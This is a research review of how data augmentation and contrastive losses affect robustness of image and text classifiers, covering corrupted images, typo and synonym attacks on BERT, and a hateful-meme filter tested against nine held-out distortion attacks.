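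The averages combine very different results on individual corruptions. On CIFAR-10, Patch Gaussian cut the error on blue noise, one of the new corruptions, from 42.9% to 9.0%. It raised the error on chromatic aberration, which shifts the colour channels against each other as a poor lens does, from 42.9% to 59.5%. The averages also depend a good deal on which corruptions are included. Without blue noise and a checkerboard pattern, the error on ImageNet-C̄ would be 57.4% with default augmentation, 57.3% with AutoAugment and 57.2% with Patch Gaussian. AugMix would still have a small lead, at 54.3%.

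These figures come from AugMix's image edits alone. The full method adds a loss that is lower when the model makes similar predictions for a photograph and its altered copies, which is close to the alignment half of contrastive training. Mintun and colleagues note that this loss further improves results on CIFAR-10-C, but they left it out, so their experiment did not test whether it would have preserved more of the gain on dissimilar corruptions.

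### Why leaving out the exact distortion is not enough

Researchers commonly call test corruptions unseen once they have removed them from the training augmentations, but the network may still have trained on similar images. In the motion-blur experiment, the training code contained no blur operation, yet the network had trained on images that looked blurred. The resemblance isn't always obvious from the names. Patch Gaussian turned out to be similar to glass blur, because glass blur swaps nearby pixels at random and so produces something like noise.

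A classifier receives only an image's pixels, not the operation that produced them. If a shifted overlay and motion blur give nearly the same pixels, a network trained on shifted overlays has in effect been trained on motion blur too. Good results on motion blur then show only that the network works on small variations of its training augmentations.

*PRIME* (2021), which introduces another augmentation method, separately tests the idea that augmentations protect against the distortions they resemble. For 1,000 ImageNet photographs, it compares augmented copies with corrupted ones in the representation of a contrastively trained network. The median distance from a corrupted image to its closest counterpart was 0.0064 for unaltered photographs, 0.0026 for AugMix and 0.0016 for PRIME. For blur, however, AugMix produced the closer images, and it also outperformed a version of PRIME trained without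 an additional loss.

Large training sets create the same problem without any deliberate augmentation. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) searched LAION-400M, a collection of web images, and easily found pictures with noise, blur and compression damage like those in ImageNet-C. The researchers therefore designed six artificial distortions that should be rare online, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. In a 16-class test, a large network pretrained on web images correctly classified 99.8% of clean photographs, but only 45.2% of the mosaics and 24.6% of the images with stickers.

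Li and colleagues then trained the network further on these exact distortions. Its accuracy rose to 80.6% on mosaics and 67.4% on stickers, so the distorted images still contained enough information to identify many of the objects. The network had failed on these images largely because it had not been trained on the distortions.

### Contrastive networks under random corruptions

The contrastive loss adds little consistent protection of its own. The best evidence is *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), which compared eight self-supervised networks with 24 supervised ones on 17 sets of altered images. Most of the self-supervised networks did no better than the weaker supervised ones. The exceptions were three versions of SimCLR, which did markedly better on uniform noise, low contrast and images stripped of their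 coarse structure. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) had already found the same exception across twelve distortions.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained supervised networks with SimCLR's augmentations, and these networks showed the same improvements. The gains therefore came from the augmentations, not from the contrastive loss. SimCLR's augmentations do not include noise, so the result on noisy images is also encouraging for augmentation in general. However, Geirhos and colleagues did not measure how similar the augmented images are to noisy ones, so it is hard to say how far the protection extended beyond the augmentations used in training.

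Other experiments suggest that the loss also helps somewhat. Khosla and colleagues compared their supervised contrastive loss with cross-entropy on ImageNet-C. They measured mean corruption error, which is scaled so that an older network, AlexNet, scores 100, and lower scores are better. The contrastive loss reduced the score from 68.6 to 67.2 for a ResNet-50 and from 52.4 to 50.6 for the deeper ResNet-200. A related score that adjusts for differences in clean accuracy also improved, from 96.2 to 94.6 and from 69.1 to 66.5 respectively. These gains are consistent but much smaller than those from changing the augmentation.

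*A Broad Study on the Transferability of Visual Representations with Contrastive Learning* (2021) tests a method closer to a defence that adds a contrastive term to cross-entropy. The added term raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, and by 4.4 points on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and other renditions. The paper reports that contrastive losses generally improved robustness, but no single method was best on every measure. These photographs and drawings differ from clean training images in many ways at once, so the gains are weak evidence of protection against any particular distortion.

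Without labels, contrastive training often does worse than supervised training on corrupted images. Gupta and colleagues tested published ImageNet networks at the lowest severity of ImageNet-C. On average, SimCLR's accuracy fell by 33% more than the supervised network's. The accuracy of SwAV, which groups views into clusters and uses no contrastive loss, fell by 12% more. SimCLR was fairly insensitive to changes in brightness and contrast, as expected, because its colour distortion includes both. The networks were trained with different augmentations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

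*Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) reports the opposite ranking. Its contrastive networks, pretrained on clean ImageNet photographs, lost less accuracy than a supervised one when the test images were brightened or darkened, or cut into patches and shuffled. The advantage remained after fine-tuning. The brightness changes closely resemble colour jitter, so they fit the same explanation. Shuffling patches doesn't resemble any of the usual augmentations, but it destroys an object's overall shape, so a network that depends less on shape loses less accuracy.

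SimCLR also had one of the two highest error rates on corrupted images, along with SimSiam, among the six self-supervised methods compared in *Can Self-Supervised Representation Learning Methods Withstand Distribution Shifts and Corruptions?* (2023). *A Large-Scale Analysis on Contextual Self-Supervised Video Representation Learning* (2025) tested video models on four kinds of random noise and found that those trained on contrastive tasks lost a larger share of their accuracy than those trained on non-contrastive tasks. Individual models lost between 10.7% and 70.1% of their accuracy, so the choice of task and network mattered a great deal.

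In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared SimCLR with supervised training, using the same augmentations for both. They corrupted every CIFAR-10 image once, kept that corruption fixed, and trained both networks on the result. As fog or frost became heavier, the supervised network's accuracy stayed fairly stable, while SimCLR's could fall from about 80% to 40%. The labels help the supervised network learn that images with different patterns of fog belong to the same class. SimCLR has no labels, and both of its views of a photograph contain the same fog, so the fog can even help it match them.

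Van Assel and colleagues then added new corruption of the same type to each view, which makes the original pattern a less reliable cue. This improved SimCLR's accuracy in 67.5% of 80 combinations of corruption and severity. With fog at severity 4, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 67.1%. The added corruption could help even when it was much milder than the corruption already in the data. They also proved that, for linear models, supervised training overcomes a poor match between augmentation and corruption if it has enough data, but self-supervised training needs a minimum degree of match however much data it has.

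The training images were corrupted too, so this experiment measures how well each method learns from damaged data, not how well a network trained on clean photographs handles a distortion absent from its training. It still shows that using the same augmentations as a supervised network is not enough to make SimCLR as robust, and that SimCLR's performance depends heavily on whether those augmentations include the right kind of change.

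## Text augmentations: typos, letter case and substituted words

Developers make altered copies of text by misspelling a word, replacing it with a synonym or rewording the sentence. Most text encoders receive tokens rather than letters, so the number of letters an edit changes may not reflect how much it changes the encoder's input.

### How one letter changes the input

BERT, an encoder trained to fill in missing words, first splits text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Its tokeniser works through each word from left to right, each time taking the longest piece that is in the vocabulary. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, 2022) gives the example of "robustness", which becomes "robust" and "##ness", where ## marks a fragment that continues a word. A stray letter at the end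 adds a third token but leaves the first two intact, so BERT has a good chance of recognising the word.

A typo in the middle can do more damage. Suppose that the vocabulary also contains "rob" and all single letters, but no other piece that fits:

| Spelling | Tokens |
|---|---|
| robustness | robust, ##ness |
| robustnessd | robust, ##ness, ##d |
| robxstness | rob, ##x, ##s, ##t, ##ness |

Both typos change one letter, but the second replaces the token "robust" with an unrelated word and three single letters. The number of edited letters is therefore a poor measure of how much the encoder's input changes.

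Tokens also make optimised attacks harder to find. PGD relies on small steps, but there is no small step from one token to another, and two typos of the same word can produce different numbers of tokens. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) conclude for this reason that PGD can't be applied to BERT. Attackers instead try many candidate edits and keep the most damaging, but they can't try them all. Even if each word gets at most one edit and keeps its first and last letters, "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 possible versions, and a typical film review has about 10⁹⁷. A model that survives such a search may still fail on a version the attacker did not try.

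### Which alterations keep the meaning

| Augmentation | Example | Effect on meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Random or keyboard typo | committee → comnittee | Usually none, but some typos produce another word |
| Common misspelling | committee → comittee | None |
| Change of case | committee → COMMITTEE | None, apart from pairs such as "us" and "US" |
| Lookalike character | closed → cl0sed | None for a human reader |
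| Synonym | a good film → a good movie | Usually small, depending on context |
| Random token substitution | a good film → a good harbour | Often large |
| Back-translation | Translate into another language and back | Usually small, though wording and word order change |

Changes of case affect only some encoders. Jones and colleagues used the "uncased" version of BERT, which converts all text to lower case before splitting it, so training it on capital letters would have no effect. A case-sensitive encoder may split a word in capitals into several fragments. Lookalikes are difficult because the tokeniser has no information about the shapes of characters. People easily read "cl0sed" as "closed", as Sperduti and Moreo (2025) note in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, but the tokeniser treats a zero as no more similar to an "o" than any other character.

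Random token substitution replaces some words with others drawn from the whole vocabulary, so it can turn a sentence into nonsense. A news item about football usually remains recognisable as sport after a few substitutions because many other words indicate the topic, but a short film review may lose the one word that made it positive.

### Synonym views and the attacks they resemble

Synonyms have the advantage of keeping the meaning. In *SCAT*, Wu and Yeung (2023) compared the two on AG News, a collection of news items in four topics. They made two views of each item, trained an encoder with SimCLR's loss, and then trained a linear classifier on the frozen encoder.

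Wu and Yeung tested the classifiers with two optimised attacks on 1,000 news items. TextFooler replaces the words that most affect the classifier's output with synonyms, which it finds by comparing word vectors. BERT-Attack uses replacements that BERT predicts would fit the context. These include antonyms, because "good" and "bad" fit the same gap, so Wu and Yeung also ran the attack with antonyms filtered out.

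The table gives accuracy in percent. Each contrastive result comes from one training run. The "new network" has the same design as BERT but started from random weights.

| Encoder and views | Unaltered text | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BERT-Attack, no antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no contrastive training | 95.3 | 16.6 | 19.8 | 41.7 |
| BERT, random substitution | 92.4 | 37.2 | 33.6 | 50.3 |
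| BERT, synonyms | 89.4 | 63.4 | 18.6 | 30.2 |
| New network, random substitution | 84.6 | 13.1 | 11.9 | 21.7 |
| New network, synonyms | 34.0 | 25.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Contrastive training on synonym views gave BERT by far the best protection against TextFooler, but the same encoder did worse against BERT-Attack than BERT without any contrastive training. Wu and Yeung suggest that the encoder had overfitted to the synonyms used in training. They had chosen those synonyms by following the paper that introduced TextFooler, so the training views used much the same replacements as that attack, while BERT-Attack gets its replacements from a different source.

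Mintun and colleagues found a similar pattern for images, where Patch Gaussian improved performance on blue noise but worsened it on chromatic aberration. Here, protection did not carry over from one text attack to the other, even though both replace words with plausible alternatives and might well be classed as the same type of attack. Wu and Yeung did not measure how similar the training views were to each attack, so similarity is a plausible but unproven explanation.

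They also offer an explanation for the loss of accuracy on unaltered text. Two versions of a sentence that differ only in synonyms already have very similar representations, so the encoder can match them without learning much about the language. The new network learned so little that it classified only 34.0% of the news items correctly, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four topics. BERT had already learned the language and lost less accuracy. Random substitution makes matching harder because any particular word may be missing from one of the views.

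Wu and Yeung therefore kept random substitution and added a third, adversarial view. To make it, they replaced the 30% of words that most affected the contrastive loss with suggestions from BERT. Averaged over three runs, the adversarial view raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 38.1% to 45.1%. But a third random view raised it to 44.4%, so almost all of the gain came from having an extra view of any kind. Under BERT-Attack, the extra random view did much better than the adversarial one when antonyms were allowed (41.9% versus 31.7%) and slightly worse when they were not (55.9% versus 58.7%).

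On DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, the adversarial view helped more, raising accuracy under TextFooler from 32.5% to 48.3%. Wu and Yeung ran the comparison with a third random view only on AG News, so it isn't clear how much of the larger gain came from the search for damaging words.

### Back-translation and adversarial views

In *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021) compared adversarial views with back-translated ones. They trained BERT contrastively on unlabelled text, pairing each text with one altered copy, and then fine-tuned all its weights on unaltered labelled examples.

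Meng and colleagues generated their adversarial views with a method called Geometry Attack. It finds the word with the most influence on the contrastive loss and uses BERT to generate possible replacements. It discards those whose word vectors differ too much from the original's, and picks the one that moves the text's representation furthest in the direction that raises the loss. It then repeats this for further words. For testing, they used the same method with the classification loss instead, along with three other word-substitution attacks, TextFooler, PWWS and BAE-R.

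The table shows how often each attack succeeded on IMDB, a set of positive and negative film reviews. An attack succeeds if it changes the answer on a review that the classifier had got right, so lower rates are better. The last two rows include supervised adversarial training.

| Training | Geometry Attack | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.2% | 54.0% |
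| Back-translation views, then fine-tuning | 93.3% | 96.6% | 95.1% | 52.0% |
| Adversarial views, then fine-tuning | 84.2% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 48.0% |
| Adversarial training only | 51.4% | 75.3% | 79.1% | 35.1% |
| Adversarial views, then adversarial training | 48.7% | 74.4% | 77.6% | 31.8% |

Replacing back-translation with adversarial views cut the success rate of Geometry Attack from 93.3% to 84.2%. This is the easiest case for the defence, because Geometry Attack also generated the training views. The three attacks that were absent from training also succeeded less often, and the improvement against TextFooler was almost as large. However, all four attacks replace words with similar words, and Geometry Attack filters its candidates with the same word vectors that TextFooler uses to find synonyms.

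Every classifier labelled about 92% of the reviews correctly before the attack. Under Geometry Attack, robust accuracy works out at roughly 1% with fine-tuning only, 6% with back-translation, 15% with adversarial views and 45% with adversarial training. Contrastive training on back-translated rewordings therefore gave almost no protection, and adversarial views gave far less than adversarial training with labels. Combining adversarial views with adversarial training added another one to three percentage points.

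The benefit also depended on the text used for contrastive training. When Meng and colleagues trained with adversarial views on DBpedia before fine-tuning on IMDB, Geometry Attack succeeded 92.3% of the time, compared with 84.2% after contrastive training on the IMDB reviews. DBpedia is several times larger, but its size did not make up for the difference in subject and style.

The defence looked stronger against attacks aimed at another model. On AG News, Geometry Attack succeeded 76.5% of the time when it targeted the contrastively trained classifier directly. When Meng and colleagues reused texts that the attack had generated against an ordinary BERT classifier, only 30.2% succeeded. Testing with the reused texts alone would therefore have overstated the protection considerably.

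Wu and Yeung's gains are larger than these, probably in large part because they froze the encoder. When they fine-tuned an encoder trained with an adversarial view, its accuracy on AG News under TextFooler fell from 43.8% to 21.5%, about five percentage points above ordinary BERT, also fine-tuned. Under BERT-Attack, it fell from 31.5% to 9.7%, about half of ordinary BERT's 19.8%. They suggest that fine-tuning on unaltered text overwrites the robust weights. They did not compare against a frozen BERT without contrastive training, so freezing may itself explain part of the original gain.

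Neither study trained a classifier with cross-entropy on the same random substitutions or back-translations, so plain augmentation might have done as well.

### Contrastive training on typos

There is less evidence on misspellings. Aggarwal and colleagues include typos among the text augmentations for their hateful-meme classifier, but the clearest comparison of typo augmentation and a contrastive loss comes from research on search engines rather than classifiers.

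Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas trained a BERT system that finds the passages most relevant to a question. Its usual loss resembles the contrastive loss in that it pulls a question's vector towards the vector of a relevant passage and pushes it away from those of irrelevant passages. They tried two ways of preparing the system for misspelt questions. The first, typo augmentation, trains the system on either a question or its misspelt copy, chosen at random with equal probability. The second uses the contrastive loss, with a question and its misspelt copy as a positive pair.

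The table shows how often the top five passages contained the answer to questions people typed into Google. In the last column, the typos are in phrases, often names, that the question shares with the relevant passage.

| Training | Correct spelling | Typos in random words | Typos in shared phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss only | 67.3% | 49.5% | 38.9% |
| With contrastive loss | 66.3% | 55.5% | 44.0% |
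| With typo augmentation | 66.5% | 60.7% | 51.7% |
| With both | 67.5% | 62.1% | 53.2% |

Augmentation alone helped about twice as much as the contrastive loss. Adding the loss to augmentation improved the result by another 1.4 points for typos in random words. This small gain may not come entirely from the loss, because the combined system trained on both the question and its misspelt copy at every update, while augmentation alone trained on only one of them.

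The same generator produced the typos in training and in the test, so the test included no new type of typo, but some of the misspelt words were new or rare. All the systems did worse when the misspelt word had seldom appeared in the training questions, and the combined training's lead grew as the words became rarer. The contrastive loss may therefore help an encoder apply what it has learned about typos to unfamiliar words. The combined system also beat an ordinary one that received the questions with the misspelt words deleted, so it was doing more than ignoring those words.

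In *RoCBert*, Su, Shi and colleagues (2022) used contrastive training on character changes in Chinese, at a much larger scale. They altered about 15% of the characters in each sentence, replacing them with characters that sound or look alike, splitting them into parts, writing them in Latin letters, or inserting, swapping and deleting them. They also used synonyms, and sometimes applied several changes to the same character. They pretrained the model on two terabytes of text, with a contrastive loss that paired each sentence with its altered copy and a second loss for filling in missing words. The model also takes each character's sound and shape as input.

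On a set of Chinese reviews altered by the RoCBert paper's own methods, RoCBert classified 81.6% correctly, compared with 60.1% for ChineseBert, the next best model of its size. Two other attacks were optimised against the classifier. Under TextFooler, RoCBert scored 83.1% and ChineseBert 65.7%. Under Argot, which is designed for Chinese, they scored 68.4% and 47.8%. ChineseBert also receives the sound and shape of characters, so those features can't explain RoCBert's whole lead. But the comparison does not separate the effect of the contrastive loss from that of exposure to altered text. RoCBert's training also already covered both synonyms and changes specific to Chinese.

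Su and colleagues also collected 2,000 toxic messages from a chat platform. Users had disguised 90% of them to get past the platform's filters. RoCBert distinguished the toxic messages from harmless ones better than the other models did. This test is more realistic than any of the automatic attacks because people invented the disguises. However, the test set has only about 400 messages, and many of the disguises may resemble the alterations used in training.

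Sperduti and Moreo observe that research on misspellings has declined since large language models arrived, with a particular lack of new methods, probably because experiments on such models are expensive. New methods may also be less needed. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) describes earlier tests in which GPT-4 coped best with misspellings and came close to human readers. Those tests do not show how well a smaller encoder in a content filter would cope.

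### Typo defences without a contrastive loss

An encoder can learn to treat two spellings alike without negative examples. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning for Text Classification with Multi-source Noise Simulation*, did this for handwriting that software had converted into text. They simulated the software's errors in three ways, including with a network trained on 40,000 pairs of correct and misread texts. A "stability loss" penalised differences between the classifier's outputs for a clean sentence and its altered copy, and each round of training concentrated on the copies whose representations were furthest from those of the originals.

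The test sentences contained real errors, produced when more than 20 people wrote out Chinese sentences by hand, photographed them and ran the pictures through commercial text-recognition software. The classifier had to find metaphors, and Xu and colleagues scored it by F1, which combines the share of metaphors found with the share of its detections that were correct. On text from the more error-prone of the two programs, BERT scored 0.838 after training on clean text, 0.854 with random edits, 0.852 with all the simulated errors, and 0.871 when the stability loss and the selection of difficult copies were added. On sentences with parallel structure, the scores were 0.659, 0.702, 0.719 and 0.753, in the same order. The benefit of training on crude random edits therefore carried over fairly well to real errors, and training the model to treat the copies alike improved the scores further. The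 test sets contain only 156 metaphors and 48 parallel sentences, so small differences between methods mean little.

Jones and colleagues went further by replacing different spellings with the same word before the classifier receives them. Their method sorts 100,000 common words into groups and replaces every word with the most frequent member of its group. A misspelt word goes to the group of the most frequent word it could have come from. But "aut" could be a typo of "at" or "aunt". To guarantee the same result for every typo of both words, the method would have to put "at" and "aunt" in the same group. The classifier could then no longer tell the two words apart, so the groups are a compromise between protection and accuracy.

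The method has a similar goal to contrastive training, but it is designed to give different spellings the same encoding without a contrastive loss. For 66% of film reviews in one dataset, every permitted typo led to the same encoded text, whereas a contrastive loss only reduces the average distance between the spellings sampled in training. The small number of encodings also let Jones and colleagues check every permitted combination of typos, so the table shows the exact worst-case accuracy for Robust Encodings. The other defences faced only a limited search, so their true worst-case accuracy is probably lower than shown. The table's figures are averages over six language tasks.

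| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered text | Accuracy under optimised typos |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without a defence | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| Training on random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% |
| Automatic typo correction | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| Robust Encodings | 76.1% | 71.3% |

Training on random typos, with four misspelt copies of every example, gave little protection against typos chosen to fool the model. On one of the six tasks, it lowered accuracy under attack from 10.0% to 1.0%. Robust Encodings protected far better but lowered accuracy on unaltered text by ten percentage points.

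That protection applies only to typos that make one edit per word and leave the first and last letters unchanged. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* that typo defences of this kind work only under such strict assumptions, and that earlier tests had overestimated how well they worked.

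## A test on hateful memes with nine attacks held out of training

A meme is a picture with a short text laid over it, and someone who wants to get a hateful one past a filter can alter either part. Aggarwal and colleagues tested a defence that covers both. They added a contrastive loss to a hateful-meme classifier and tried nine attacks that they had kept out of its training. On average, the contrastive loss made the classifier worse. Their experiment comes closest, among those on this kind of defence, to the situation of a content filter whose opponents change their methods.

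### Three datasets and three classifiers

| Dataset | Memes | Test memes | Share hateful | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBHM | 10,000 | 1,000 | 38% | Partly artificial memes from Facebook's Hateful Memes collection |
| HarMeme | 3,544 | 354 | 26% | Memes about COVID-19 and US politics from social media |
| MAMI | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50% | Memes about women, labelled misogynist or not |

FBHM contains "benign confounders", which are harmless memes made by changing the picture or the text of a hateful one. A classifier that relies on only the picture or only the text can't tell such memes from the hateful originals.

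Aggarwal and colleagues trained three classifiers. UNITER and VisualBERT process the words together with vectors describing 36 regions of the picture. The third, Rob+ResNet, has one network for the text and another for the picture, and combines their outputs only at the end. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless memes, which counts both classes equally even if one is rare. On unaltered memes, the classifiers scored about 85 on MAMI, between 74 and 79 on HarMeme, and between 61 and 64 on FBHM.

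The datasets include the text of each meme, but a filter on a real platform receives only the picture. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore used Google's optical character recognition (OCR) software to read the text from the image. An attacker who distorts the image can then cause errors in two ways, by changing the picture the classifier receives and by making the OCR software misread the words.

### The nine attacks

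The attacker in this study knows only that the classifier uses words and pixels, and has an ordinary image editor. The attacks, applied only to the test memes, are:

- a small added word, "LOVE", in five-pixel type at a random place in the picture;
- blurred text;
- salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) in the area around the text;
- light salt-and-pepper noise over the whole picture;
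- heavy salt-and-pepper noise over the whole picture;
- a newsprint effect, which imitates the dots of a printed newspaper photograph;
- light spreading, which swaps pixels at random and makes the picture look jittery;
- heavy spreading;
- the added word combined with salt-and-pepper noise over the picture.

These are random distortions, not optimised attacks, although people chose the types deliberately. "LOVE", for example, had misled text classifiers in earlier research.

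Heavy spreading did the most damage. On HarMeme, it lowered macro-F1 by 28.2 points for VisualBERT, 27.7 for UNITER and 25.4 for Rob+ResNet. (Aggarwal and colleagues call these figures percentages, but the arithmetic in their results suggests they are differences in points.) All three classifiers then scored between 47 and 51. Flipping a coin for each meme would score about 47, if the test set has the same share of hateful memes as the whole dataset. The paper's abstract mentions drops "as high as 10%", which is close to UNITER's average drop on HarMeme but far below the worst cases.

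On FBHM, the average drop was only 0.8 points for UNITER, 1.6 for Rob+ResNet and 2.2 for VisualBERT. The scores also had less room to fall on this dataset. UNITER started at 63.5, and guessing would score about 50 on the balanced test set.

Attacks on the text alone usually did less harm than attacks on the whole image, and a few raised the score. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that the training data may already have contained similar distortions. Noise over the whole image also covers the words and may cause OCR errors, so the greater effect of the image attacks doesn't show that the classifiers depend mainly on the visual content.

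Later studies have looked at the two parts separately. *Rainbow Noise* (2025) set out to measure how much caption noise and image noise each harm two newer detectors, MemeCLIP and MemeBLIP2. *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning* (2026) deals with memes whose text is missing altogether. It compares several OCR programs by the share of words they get wrong. It also trains a classifier that maps picture and text separately into a shared representation, so the classifier can still work without the text.

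### The contrastive defence and its rival

Aggarwal and colleagues made one altered copy of each training meme by applying one of five image changes (blur, random noise, colour jitter, horizontal flip or greyscale) and a text change (altered letter case, lookalike characters or typos). The original and the copy formed a positive pair, whereas SimCLR pairs two altered copies. They calculated a SimCLR-style loss separately for the image and the text, at a temperature of 0.5, and added both losses to the cross-entropy loss.

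They report results for only this temperature. Chen and colleagues had found that temperature made a difference of several percentage points on ImageNet, so another setting might have given better results on memes too.

The rival defence was VILLA, an existing method that Aggarwal and colleagues class as adversarial training. The classifier turns a meme's words and image regions into vectors, called embeddings. VILLA adds small perturbations to these embeddings, rather than to the meme itself, while training the classifier to keep giving the correct answer. It perturbs the embeddings of only the text or only the picture at a time. Working on embeddings makes small changes to the text possible, because an embedding can change by any amount, while there is no small step from one word to another.

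Aggarwal and colleagues tried VILLA during pretraining and during fine-tuning, starting from uniform noise in both. They also tried Gaussian noise in fine-tuning, and this worked best. They used three adversarial steps, presumably to make the noise more damaging. In a separate test, adding up to five adversarial examples per training meme did not hurt performance, but it declined steadily with more.

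They also combined the two defences in an ensemble, which averages the two trained classifiers' probabilities. If one classifier gives a meme a 70% probability of being hateful and the other gives it 40%, the ensemble gives it 55%.

### Results for UNITER

Aggarwal and colleagues report the defences' effects only for UNITER, though they say the other classifiers showed similar trends. Their results table shows the score under attack without the defence minus the score under attack with it, so a positive number means the defence made things worse. The tables here reverse the sign, so a positive number means an improvement.

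The first table gives changes in macro-F1, in points. The "attack" columns show how each attack changed the undefended classifier's score. The "defence" columns show how much training with the contrastive loss changed the score under the same attack.

| Attack | MAMI: attack | MAMI: defence | FBHM: attack | FBHM: defence | HarMeme: attack | HarMeme: defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added word | −0.19 | −4.61 | −0.13 | +1.08 | +1.48 | +1.04 |
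| Blurred text | −1.29 | −5.37 | +1.44 | +1.60 | −9.99 | +0.34 |
| Noise on text | −0.09 | −7.60 | +1.64 | +2.25 | −3.89 | −0.53 |
| Light noise | −2.29 | −7.80 | −0.34 | +2.00 | −4.89 | −3.66 |
| Heavy noise | −4.42 | −9.32 | −2.04 | +0.08 | −16.62 | +1.65 |
| Newsprint | −6.81 | −11.12 | −3.29 | −4.64 | −7.86 | −2.56 |
| Light spreading | −1.19 | −3.40 | −0.52 | +2.32 | −13.39 | −1.58 |
| Heavy spreading | −5.14 | −4.72 | −2.70 | −1.92 | −27.66 | −3.32 |
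| Added word and noise | −5.30 | −16.06 | −1.40 | −3.36 | −6.61 | −3.70 |
| Average | −2.97 | −7.78 | −0.82 | −0.06 | −9.94 | −1.37 |

The contrastive loss helped in 9 of the 27 cases, by at most 2.32 points. It never helped on MAMI, or against newsprint, heavy spreading or the combined attack on any dataset. The largest drop was 16.06 points.

The second table compares the average effects of the three defences.

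| Defence | MAMI | FBHM | HarMeme | Cases improved, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss | −7.78 | −0.06 | −1.37 | 9 |
| VILLA | −3.22 | +2.27 | +0.48 | 13 |
| Ensemble | −2.28 | +2.52 | +0.85 | 12 |

VILLA did better than the contrastive loss on all three datasets, and the ensemble had a slightly better average than VILLA on each. Contrastive training may have contributed to the ensemble's gain, but averaging two classifiers often helps simply because they make different mistakes. Testing whether the contrastive loss mattered would require comparing this ensemble with one made of two separately trained VILLA classifiers, a comparison Aggarwal and colleagues do not report.

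The abstract says that the ensemble could "(re)gain back the performance to a large extent for certain attacks" on two datasets. This is true in some cases. On FBHM, heavy noise lowered UNITER's score by 2.04 points and the ensemble recovered 1.91. On HarMeme, noise on the text lowered the score by 3.89 points and the ensemble recovered 2.56. But against the most damaging attack, heavy spreading on HarMeme, it recovered only 5.08 of the 27.66 points lost. Averaged over all nine attacks on HarMeme, it recovered 0.85 of 9.94 points. The abstract gives no separate result for the contrastive loss, so a reader could easily assume that this loss function helped on its own.

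Small differences in these tables deserve little weight. Aggarwal and colleagues give a single figure for each case, with no measure of how much it would vary between training runs. HarMeme has only 354 test memes, so one percentage point of accuracy is three or four memes. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, since the defence results imply a score on unaltered HarMeme memes 1.16 points higher than the attack results imply. Four of the nine improvements are smaller than this discrepancy, but most of the losses on MAMI are several times larger.

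### A probable cost on unaltered memes

Aggarwal and colleagues do not report how the defended classifiers scored on unaltered memes. The added-word attack gives a rough indication, because it hardly affected the undefended classifier. On MAMI, it lowered the score of undefended UNITER by 0.19 points, but UNITER trained with the contrastive loss scored 4.61 points below the undefended version under the same attack. Noise on the text lowered the undefended classifier's score by only 0.09 points, and the defended one scored 7.60 points below it under that attack.

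The most likely explanation is that contrastive training made the classifier several points less accurate on MAMI in general, including on unaltered memes. The defended classifier might instead have become unusually sensitive to small additions. But "CARESS" gave the same results as "LOVE", so the meaning of the word seems to have made no difference. The letters may have been too small for the OCR software to read, in which case the classifier received an almost unaltered meme.

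The gains on FBHM can be read the same way. Five attacks lowered the undefended classifier's score by about half a point or less, or raised it, and the contrastive loss added between 1.08 and 2.32 points under each of them. The other four attacks lowered the score by 1.40 to 3.29 points. Under these, the contrastive loss raised the score by 0.08 points in one case and lowered it by 1.92 to 4.64 points in the other three. The loss seems to have made the classifier slightly more accurate on lightly altered memes without protecting it against the attacks that lowered its score most.

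VILLA and the ensemble may owe part of their success on FBHM to a similar general improvement. The ensemble's largest gain, 6.39 points, came under the added-word attack. That attack had lowered the undefended classifier's score by only 0.13 points, so recovery from the attack can't explain the whole gain.

A later experiment by Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection*, offers some support for the idea that a contrastive loss can lower accuracy on unaltered memes. They trained Qwen2VL-7B, a large model that accepts images and text, to recognise hateful memes. Without a contrastive loss, it correctly classified 81.4% of memes in the Hateful Memes dataset and 86.2% in HarMeme. When they added a contrastive loss and trained with all the losses at once, accuracy fell to 77.8% and 83.4%. When they instead used the contrastive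 loss in a second stage of training, with the large model frozen, accuracy rose to 82.1% and 88.1%.

Mei and colleagues attribute the difference to a conflict between learning the task and arranging the representations. Their contrastive loss pairs memes by label and uses no altered copies, unlike the one in the attack study. But Aggarwal and colleagues also trained with cross-entropy and a contrastive loss at the same time, so they may have had the same conflict.

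### How new were the attacks?

Most of the nine attacks resemble alterations used in training, although Aggarwal and colleagues call all nine unseen because they did not train on the attacks themselves. The training alterations include blur and random noise, and the attacks include blurred text and four kinds of salt-and-pepper noise, counting the combined attack. Spreading also somewhat resembles noise, since moving pixels at random breaks up smooth areas. Only the newsprint effect and the added word have no obvious counterpart among the training alterations.

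Mintun and colleagues found that, for photographs, protection extends mainly to distortions that resemble the training augmentations. If the same were true here, the contrastive loss should have helped most against blur and noise. The results fit this prediction poorly. The defence lost points against newsprint on every dataset, which is consistent with the prediction, but it also lost points against light noise on two of the three datasets and did worst against the combined attack, which includes noise. It did badly even though overlap with the training alterations made the test easier in principle.

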